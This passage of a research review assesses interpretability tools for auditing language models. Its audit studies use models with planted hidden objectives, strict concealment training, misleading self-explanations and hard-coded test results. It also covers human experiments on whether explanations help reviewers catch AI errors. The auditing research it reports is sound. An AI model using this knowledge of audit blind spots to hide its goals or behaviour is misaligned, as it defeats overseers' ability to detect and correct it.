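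The gains from black-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. Text completion with generated inputs succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and the four versions are equally common, so its average on transcript-trained models works out to about 31%. The difference is probably because document training uses thousands of texts about the model's supposed flaws, so a model asked to continue plain text may produce another one. On transcript-trained models with strict concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

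### When useful evidence doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving each tool's output directly to a language model and asking it to guess the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

The agent often underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never called it. When it could prefill answers, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

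Tools also drew the agent away from better lines of enquiry. A model under honesty steering often falsely admits to misbehaviour, and the agent followed up these admissions. In another condition, the agent received summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had held with the model. Agents that read the summaries probed the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their probes to test ideas from the summaries.

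Finally, the agent could have the right evidence but fail to see what it meant. One planted behaviour was to hard-code the expected results of programming tests, so that a program passes without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

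In other cases the features did help. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, because features about governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with generated prefills or text completions. Prefills and text completions don't require access to activations, so an investigator without that access could have done better than one using sparse autoencoders.

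A stronger agent might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The scores therefore measure how well a tool works for a particular investigator when its output is presented in a particular way.

### Pando

Zhong and colleagues wanted to remove the advantage of asking better questions, so they fixed the questions in advance. Their test models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields. Each model follows a planted decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if logging is off, oversight is low and the estimated risk is above 70.

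The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples per rule. Some models also learned to give a faithful explanation after each answer. Others learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that the rule didn't use, and the rest had no training in explaining their answers. The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of three explanation conditions, four rule sizes and three scenarios, for a total of 720.

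An investigating agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers. In some conditions, it also saw one tool's output or the model's own explanations. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that fitted this evidence, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 further inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

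| Evidence added to the ten answers | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

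When explanations were absent or misleading, gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and no other white-box tool gave a reliable benefit. When explanations were faithful, relevance patching added 6.4 points, less than the 8.8 gained by asking the model. Without that baseline, relevance patching would have looked like a success.

Relevance patching helped more when there was less evidence. With three answers instead of ten, it added about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading. It also improved the identification of relevant fields much more than it improved accuracy. For the largest rules, the score for naming the right fields rose from 34 to 57 out of 100, but accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. An investigator who knows that income matters still has to find the cut-off, and a rule with four fields has 15 branching points, each with its own threshold.

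To find out why gradient methods did better, the researchers analysed the scores that each tool gave to fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, 19% for plain gradients, and at most about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Nearly half of the variation in logit-lens scores depended on which field was being scored, so a field such as "colour" would get much the same score whether or not the model used it to decide. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the computation of the decision, while the other readouts mostly reflect how the model represents the task.

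The researchers also had an AI agent try to build a better method, in 78 experiments over about 25 hours. Its best version beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

These results come from one small model with artificial rules. The design suits gradient methods, which score each input, because every relevant factor appears by name in the prompt. A hidden objective may not correspond to any words in the prompt. A conventional program given only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree predicted 77.1% of decisions without explanation training and 78.5% when explanations were misleading. In the misleading condition, knowing the form of the rule helped prediction about as much as relevance patching did.

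### Planted medical biases

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted behaviours that a medical model might pick up by accident. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient is young, or a low dose if the patient is Asian. The training covered only the choice of answer, so any written reasoning followed the original model's patterns.

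An agent running on Gemma 4 31B investigated 163 of these models, three times each. It began with ten of the model's biased answers and could then send prompts, ask for written reasoning and request tool outputs. A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The agent found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, and the benefit of white-box tools also varied by bias. On models with the race bias, honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoder features all helped. On models with the age bias, honesty steering lowered the score by 0.21. So a positive result for one bias is weak evidence that the tool will help with another, even with the same base model and investigator.

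The more often a model's reasoning trace openly relied on the bias, the better the agent did in black-box investigation, without tools (rank correlation 0.79). An overseer could measure how often this happens before seeking white-box access, but only for a bias it already suspects.

### Behaviours nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent read models' answers to real users' prompts and flagged anything unexpected. It then edited each prompt in several ways to find out what caused the behaviour, and sampled 30 answers to each version.

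Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that generates random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

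Each experiment produces a claim, known to be true or false, that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims from the transcript alone, or from the transcript and up to five calls to a tool. The tools were activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder and sparse autoencoders.

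None of the three tools improved on the transcript. This was true for both target models, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help either.

The tools' outputs sometimes changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements were offset by cases in which a tool missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs almost always described the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated this link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. A description might mention parameter names and a numerical range without indicating that the names caused the mistake.

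The study doesn't rule out a benefit from other tools. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor must forecast. They also didn't test gradient attribution, the one family of tools that helped in Pando. Their filters kept behaviours with a clear cause that someone could change in the prompt, and an overseer who can change the prompt doesn't need a tool to find the answer.

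Activation tools might suggest causes that nobody had thought of, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four successes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published for natural language autoencoders, including one in which an early version of Claude answered English prompts in Russian. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case for using natural language autoencoders to generate hypotheses, though a description written in hindsight may contain clues that the original investigators didn't have.

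Training on the results of prompt-editing experiments worked better. The researchers trained two models, each to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour, and both came close to the accuracy of Opus reading the transcript. However, when they trained one model on data about another, it predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. They therefore found no evidence that a model uses private knowledge of its own workings to make these predictions.

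### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so their gains are not on a common scale.

| Study | Model and behaviour | Investigator | Baseline | Tool | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One model with a concealed objective | Four human teams | No repeated control | Several, including sparse autoencoders | Unknown; three of four teams succeeded |
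| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, document training, mild concealment | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat | Five white-box tools, averaged | +6.7 points |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, strict concealment | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat | Five white-box tools, averaged | −3.5 to −3.8 points |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | All 56 models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat | Text completion with generated inputs (black-box) | +22.5 points |
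| Zhong and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, planted rules, absent or misleading explanations | GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 | Ten answers | Relevance patching | +3.7 to +4.7 points |
| Zhong and colleagues | The same | The same | The same | Sparse autoencoders; circuit tracing | −0.1 points; −1.7 to +0.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, medical biases | Gemma 4 31B | Chat, with written reasoning | Steering, Jacobian lens, sparse autoencoders | Positive for race; −0.21 for steering on age (scores from 1 to 5) |
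| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B, natural behaviours | Claude Opus 4.8 | Transcript | Activation oracles, natural language and sparse autoencoders | None |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In AuditBench, the agent doesn't know what it is looking for, so a tool can help just by identifying the right subject. For example, if a feature about regulation appears where nobody has mentioned regulation, the agent has a lead. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the claim already specifies the suspected cause and the behaviour, and the tool has to show whether that cause produces the behaviour. A readout of what a model represents suits the first task much better than the second.

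The baselines also differ in strength. An agent that can chat freely with a model has many ways to find a behaviour without a tool. In Pando, the agent has only ten answers to work from, so a tool can add more. Sparse autoencoders might still have looked somewhat better there if the agent could have asked further questions to follow up on their leads.

No two studies tested exactly the same set of tools, either. Across studies, sparse autoencoders help with some planted behaviours but not reliably with all of them. Gradient attribution did well in one study but has not been tested on natural behaviours.

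### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Minder and colleagues found earlier that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated prompts. If researchers have trained a model to hint at a secret word, for example, an investigator can find the word by reading the concepts active just before the model answers and looking for any that aren't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this strategy fails on natural behaviours because their cause is usually part of the prompt, as the parameter names were, so it doesn't stand out in the activations.

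Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models within each group showed the behaviour about equally often, because a model that shows its behaviour more often would be easier to investigate with any tool.

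One method for planting the behaviour involved altering part of the data from a model's original training and repeating that stage, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. This is probably closer to how a natural fault arises. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in only 10.8% of cases for these models, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the directly trained models.

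The researchers also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a planted behaviour. The average for the new models was 16.3%. The researchers suggest that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and that training on another model's ordinary answers avoids this.

Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning did not reliably make planted behaviours harder to find, although people had proposed it for that purpose. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the gaps between methods.

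The best results in these experiments generally came from comparing the altered model with the original. A developer often has an earlier version to compare against, but an outside assessor may not. Even a developer may not have a version that differs only in the behaviour under investigation.

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted behaviours are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a favourable setting is unlikely to find a subtle one in a real model. This reasoning holds only if planting a behaviour makes it easier for that tool to find, and Wang and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always does.

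Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models from Pando and found that fine-tuning had damaged them. Their scores for general conversation had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and a language model could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. One model that had learned only to answer "yes" or "no" wrote nothing when asked to explain its decision. They retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a method that compares better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The damage may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando, although a correlation can't establish this.

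AuditBench had a similar problem. About 11% of the pairs in its strict concealment training data contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so the affected models sometimes invented replies from the user. An investigator who reports such a fault scores zero, even though the fault is real. Sheshadri and colleagues found the error while scanning the agent's transcripts, then corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

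These flaws push results in different directions, so lowering every success rate by a fixed amount wouldn't correct for them. Among Wang and colleagues' medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models that had kept more of their conversational quality. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways and matched on how strongly they show the behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how far each test model has drifted from its original.

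Natural behaviours avoid the artefacts of planting, but researchers can score a tool's explanations of them only where another method gives the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers most want explanation tools for questions with no such check. For example, if a model behaves well in a safety test and never mentions being tested, someone may want to know whether it behaved well because it recognised the test. No simple edit to the prompt would settle that, and a tool's record on planted behaviours or misread functions is only indirect evidence that its answer is right.

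## Experiments with human reviewers

AI agents did most of the investigating in the experiments with planted behaviours. In a bank or a benefits office, the person checking a model's output is more likely to be a loan officer, a caseworker or the customer, who only has to accept or reject a single answer. Researchers have tested whether explanations help such people catch a model's errors, with mixed results. Explanations often made people more likely to accept an answer but no better at spotting a wrong one. The clearest gains came when people could check the explanation against something in front of them, such as a passage of text.

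In the standard design, participants judge cases for which the researchers know the correct answers. One group works alone, another sees an AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers compare the groups' accuracy and count how often people accept wrong advice (overreliance) and reject correct advice (underreliance).

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of oversight, because explanations can raise a reviewer's accuracy while making her worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and overrides 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 78 cases right. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the right answers but overrides only 4 of the wrong ones, so she gets 82 cases right.

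### A financial regulator's trial

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 8,860 UK adults in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Each participant imagined making five credit applications. For each one, they saw an algorithm's decision with an explanation, and either accepted or challenged the decision. The algorithm, a simple decision tree, was wrong in three of the five cases. Participants earned money for each correct judgement.

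The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of explanation. The "data" explanation listed all the information available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but didn't describe how the algorithm used it. The "features" explanation listed only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third kind combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements in the data group and, for the other groups, the difference from that figure in percentage points.

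| Case | Data | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong: false data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong: relied on a single input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong: ignored a relevant input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |

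In the last wrong decision, the algorithm rejected someone with an income of £280,000 because it never considered income. About half of the data group accepted this decision, compared with about 69% of the people who saw the rule. The losses in the last three rows are all statistically significant at the 0.1% level.

People who saw more about the algorithm's logic also felt more able to challenge it. In the data group, 72% said they were confident that they could dispute a wrong decision. The figure was 4 to 6 points higher in the other groups, even though they did worse overall. A company that tested its explanations only by asking customers whether they liked them would have chosen one that led to worse results.

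The trial had no group that received no explanation, so it can't show whether explaining the algorithm's logic is worse than explaining nothing. It also included only one case of each type of error, so some of the differences between types may come from the details of those cases. The participants were consumers, not bank staff, so the results apply more to rejected applicants than to the people who oversee the bank's model.

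### Staff who use AI recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional then chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

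About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers used LIME to calculate a grade for each characteristic and showed the grades on the screen. Under the generic AI, a female applicant could have two minus signs next to her gender. The researchers also warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

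The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with the generic AI their choices shifted against both women and Italians. Neither AI had a strong influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

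Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations. However, these professionals followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one, even with a warning and an explanation that openly showed the discrimination. This may be partly because the experiment paid them for picking good performers and not for being fair. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

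Reviewers' own preferences also affected which advice they took. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports that public officials who deal directly with citizens trust AI recommendations if these confirm their own professional judgement. An explanation is less likely to correct someone who looks to the AI to confirm what they already think.

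### Explanations written in plain language

Language models can now explain their answers in prose, which is easier to read than a chart of feature scores. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested such explanations alongside AI advice. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.50). When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20).

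This resembles the reviewer whose accuracy rises because she agrees more often. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the extra acceptances add about 3.8 correct decisions per 100, and any loss from missed errors is small. If the AI is usually wrong, the same change in behaviour could do harm. The study cautions against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

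A fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) had a somewhat better outcome. Its explanations quoted relevant evidence and described how it contributed to the AI's verdict or certainty. People who saw them accepted wrong verdicts no more often than people who saw none, but the explanations didn't reduce this overreliance either. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that more abstract summaries could persuade people of false conclusions, so quoting the evidence may have prevented this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes what may be the same experiment, with test statistics that imply 208 participants. It found no significant difference in overreliance between explanation conditions (p = 0.307), but a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

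*Show me the evidence* also warns that cherry-picked quotations could be highly persuasive. Nobody in the experiment had an interest in misleading the participants, but the companies that Bordt and colleagues describe can choose which explanation to supply.

The largest benefit appeared in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which tests reading and logical reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants answers from a model that was right 60% of the time, with different kinds of support:

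| Support | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this experiment with LSAT questions, a language model's explanations improved both kinds of judgement, and only the participants who saw them did better than the model working alone. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the passage and may notice where it fails. The explanations may also have helped by teaching people how to approach the question. An explanation can do that without showing why the model chose its answer, so a reviewer who has learned to solve the problem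 still doesn't know whether the explanation was faithful.

### What the earlier experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

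Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. If so, overseers are in the weakest position when the model is much better at the task than they are.

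Two well-known experiments had already cast doubt on explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. According to Belton and colleagues' summary, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that giving people more information about a model could make its mistakes harder to detect.

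Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. This may go too far, because 97.7% of the variation in the experiments' results reflects differences between the studies rather than chance. Some explanations could therefore help and others harm, even though the average effect is near zero.

### Why errors get past people who see explanations

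Belton and colleagues suggest that their results may be due to overload, since a reader with more to look at may be less likely to notice the one item that's wrong. Overload can't fully explain the results, though. The features explanation listed fewer inputs than the data explanation and left out the averages and sources, but people who saw it still missed more of the errors in the algorithm's logic.

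Belton and colleagues' other hypothesis fits these errors better. Someone who sees a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is good. For example, if a bank rejects everyone with a recent debt collection account, an applicant who had one would conclude that the decision was correct, even if she earns £180,000 a year. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered detection by 12 points when the algorithm relied on a single input, but by only about 2 points when the data was false. Part of this pattern may have a simpler cause. The data explanation showed the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, which could have made an unusually high income easy to notice.

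Explanations can also lead people to trust an AI more than is warranted. A fluent explanation can make an answer seem well founded to someone who hasn't examined it. Participants in the credit trial became more confident as their judgement got worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people accepted more correct advice but didn't reject more of the wrong advice.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and a proper check takes four minutes. A reviewer who checks every case needs 400 minutes, or 80 minutes for each error found, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip the checks. If the explanation cites the exact line of a bank statement, a check might take only 30 seconds, which would reduce the time per error to 10 minutes. A SHAP chart wouldn't shorten the check, because nothing in the applicant's file can confirm or refute a score of +0.2 for income.

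This would explain the gains on LSAT questions and the lack of extra overreliance in the fact-checking experiment, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. In the credit trial, false data was the only error that participants could directly verify, by comparing the algorithm's record with the applicant's profile. More than 90% of participants in every group caught it, and the explanations barely changed that figure, so detection depended on how easy the error was to check.

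### Feedback, experience and training

Participants in a typical experiment have little opportunity to learn when an AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study consisted of a single session of about 30 cases, gave participants no practice, and did not tell them the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included a condition with such feedback.

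Explanations were associated with better results when people also received feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), a difference of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn from experience what it indicates about the AI's reliability.

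The evidence for this is still thin. The positive estimate comes from only 24 effects. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The baseline for the effects is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so a negative value doesn't mean that people would have done better without the explanation.

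If feedback matters, many overseers will have trouble getting it. A bank can see whether the people it lends to repay, but it rarely finds out whether someone it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, if an explanation indicates that a model recognised a safety test, the reviewer may never learn whether it did. Training reviewers on past cases with known answers could partly make up for this, if those cases resemble the ones they will face later.

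Experience with AI is a poor substitute for such training. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. With text explanations, 73.3% of people without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion, compared with 36.9% of those with experience. However, bar charts misled experienced people 59.0% of the time. Experienced people were also slightly less likely to switch when they were wrong and the AI was right (47.1% against 51.0%). These figures are descriptive, and people who already use AI probably differ from others in age, education and other ways. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer who reads one kind of explanation critically may not do so with another.

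### From short experiments to real oversight

Most of these experiments tested members of the public on brief tasks, often with simple predictive models that made frequent mistakes. The AI was wrong in 60% of the credit cases and on 40% of the LSAT questions. If a deployed model is wrong 1% of the time, a session of 30 cases has a 26% chance of containing an error. Someone reviewing that model would have to stay alert through long runs of correct answers, which a half-hour experiment can't test.

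Staff also respond to their workload and their managers. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) ran a field experiment that gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The aim was to direct more effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way. The predictions came without explanations, but an explanation that works in an online survey could also change staff behaviour in unintended ways in an office.

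The bank's customer has to judge one decision, while a person investigating a language model's internals has to find a pattern of errors and work out its cause. Several recent studies have tested interpretability tools with people, but they mostly measured whether people could use or understand them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested an interface that presents analyses of a language model's components to users, and acknowledges that its study was limited to subjective ratings and short-term use. Favourable ratings are weak evidence that a tool works, since people in the credit trial who felt more confident judged worse. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) examined how the format of a feature's description affects how practitioners in interpretability, AI safety and model development understand it.

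*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to the work of finding errors. In two-hour individual video sessions, participants received a tutorial on sparse autoencoders and a practice model, then explored a classifier of news articles for 30 minutes. The tool ranks features and shows how often the classifier makes mistakes when each one is active. Participants looked for features associated with errors and for surprising features. This open-ended exploration suits a first test of whether people can use the tool. Researchers would need a second group, given the same articles, the same 30 minutes and a plain list of the classifier's mistakes, to find out whether the features lead people to errors they would otherwise miss.

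## How teams are trained to use the tools

In most experiments with explanations, participants use a tool once, after a short introduction. Staff who work with these tools have longer to learn them, but many learn on the job. Researchers have reported similar misreadings since 2020. Technical courses and official guidance now exist, and EU law sets requirements for competent overseers. It is still unclear whether any of this helps people catch more of a model's faults.

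### Who used explanations, and for what

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams hadn't adopted explanation tools, and the others described how organisations used them. The main users were the engineers who built the models, and they mostly used explanations to check their work before release. Of the eight deployments the study lists in detail, five served engineers, three served specialists (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators), and none served the people affected by the decisions.

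Engineers usually judged an explanation by whether it matched what a specialist expected, which is a poor test of faithfulness. If a loan officer expects income to matter most but the bank's model relies on postcode, an unfaithful explanation that names income will look more accurate to her than a faithful one. The organisations used mismatches to find faults in their models, but this works only if someone investigates the mismatch instead of switching to an explanation that matches expectations. Some of the organisations had specialists review explanations before customers saw them.

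### Mistakes that tutorials didn't prevent

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate carelessly filled-in missing values. This created a spike at 38 in the chart for age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike, and one of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

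Each participant had a printed tutorial that explained the charts and some of the mathematics. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a find. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names in the explanations so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it, and few voiced any suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

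A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input, so a person can read it directly. Participants made fewer reading errors with this kind of model than with SHAP charts of a more complex one. A bank could therefore reduce its training needs by choosing a simpler credit model. A company that uses a language model doesn't have this option, because nobody knows how to build one whose workings people can read directly.

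Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group with no explanation tool in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with explanation charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think the charts encouraged people to stop at the first answer that seemed good enough.

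They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A chart shows that older passengers were less likely to survive. Someone who has to reverse the prediction for a 37-year-old survivor might therefore change her age to 70. The prediction stays the same because she travelled in first class, which changes the effect of age.

Interactive tools, which let people change inputs and compare groups of cases, didn't solve the problem. Participants found them harder to use and still settled for inaccurate answers. Participants who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to judge a course by how confident its students feel afterwards.

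The two studies differ on whether experience helps. In the 2020 study, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy a model whose explanations made no sense. In the 2024 study, prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not reduce inaccurate answers. Both results could be true, since one concerns deployment decisions and the other concerns the accuracy of answers. However, the 2024 result comes from an exploratory analysis. Employers therefore can't assume that experience will replace training.

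### What practitioners report now

Practitioners have adopted the tools much more widely since these early interviews, but many still don't know how to check the results. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. The most common check was a comparison with expert knowledge, as in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews.

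The respondents often chose their methods for convenience. Eighteen cited ease of use or good documentation and 16 cited popularity, while only ten cited rigorous research. Even so, 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. With only 34 respondents, these estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who couldn't check quality is about 27% to 61%. People who like explanation tools may also have been more willing to answer. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of people who work with language software, likewise found that practitioners struggled to evaluate explanations and didn't agree on what counts as one.

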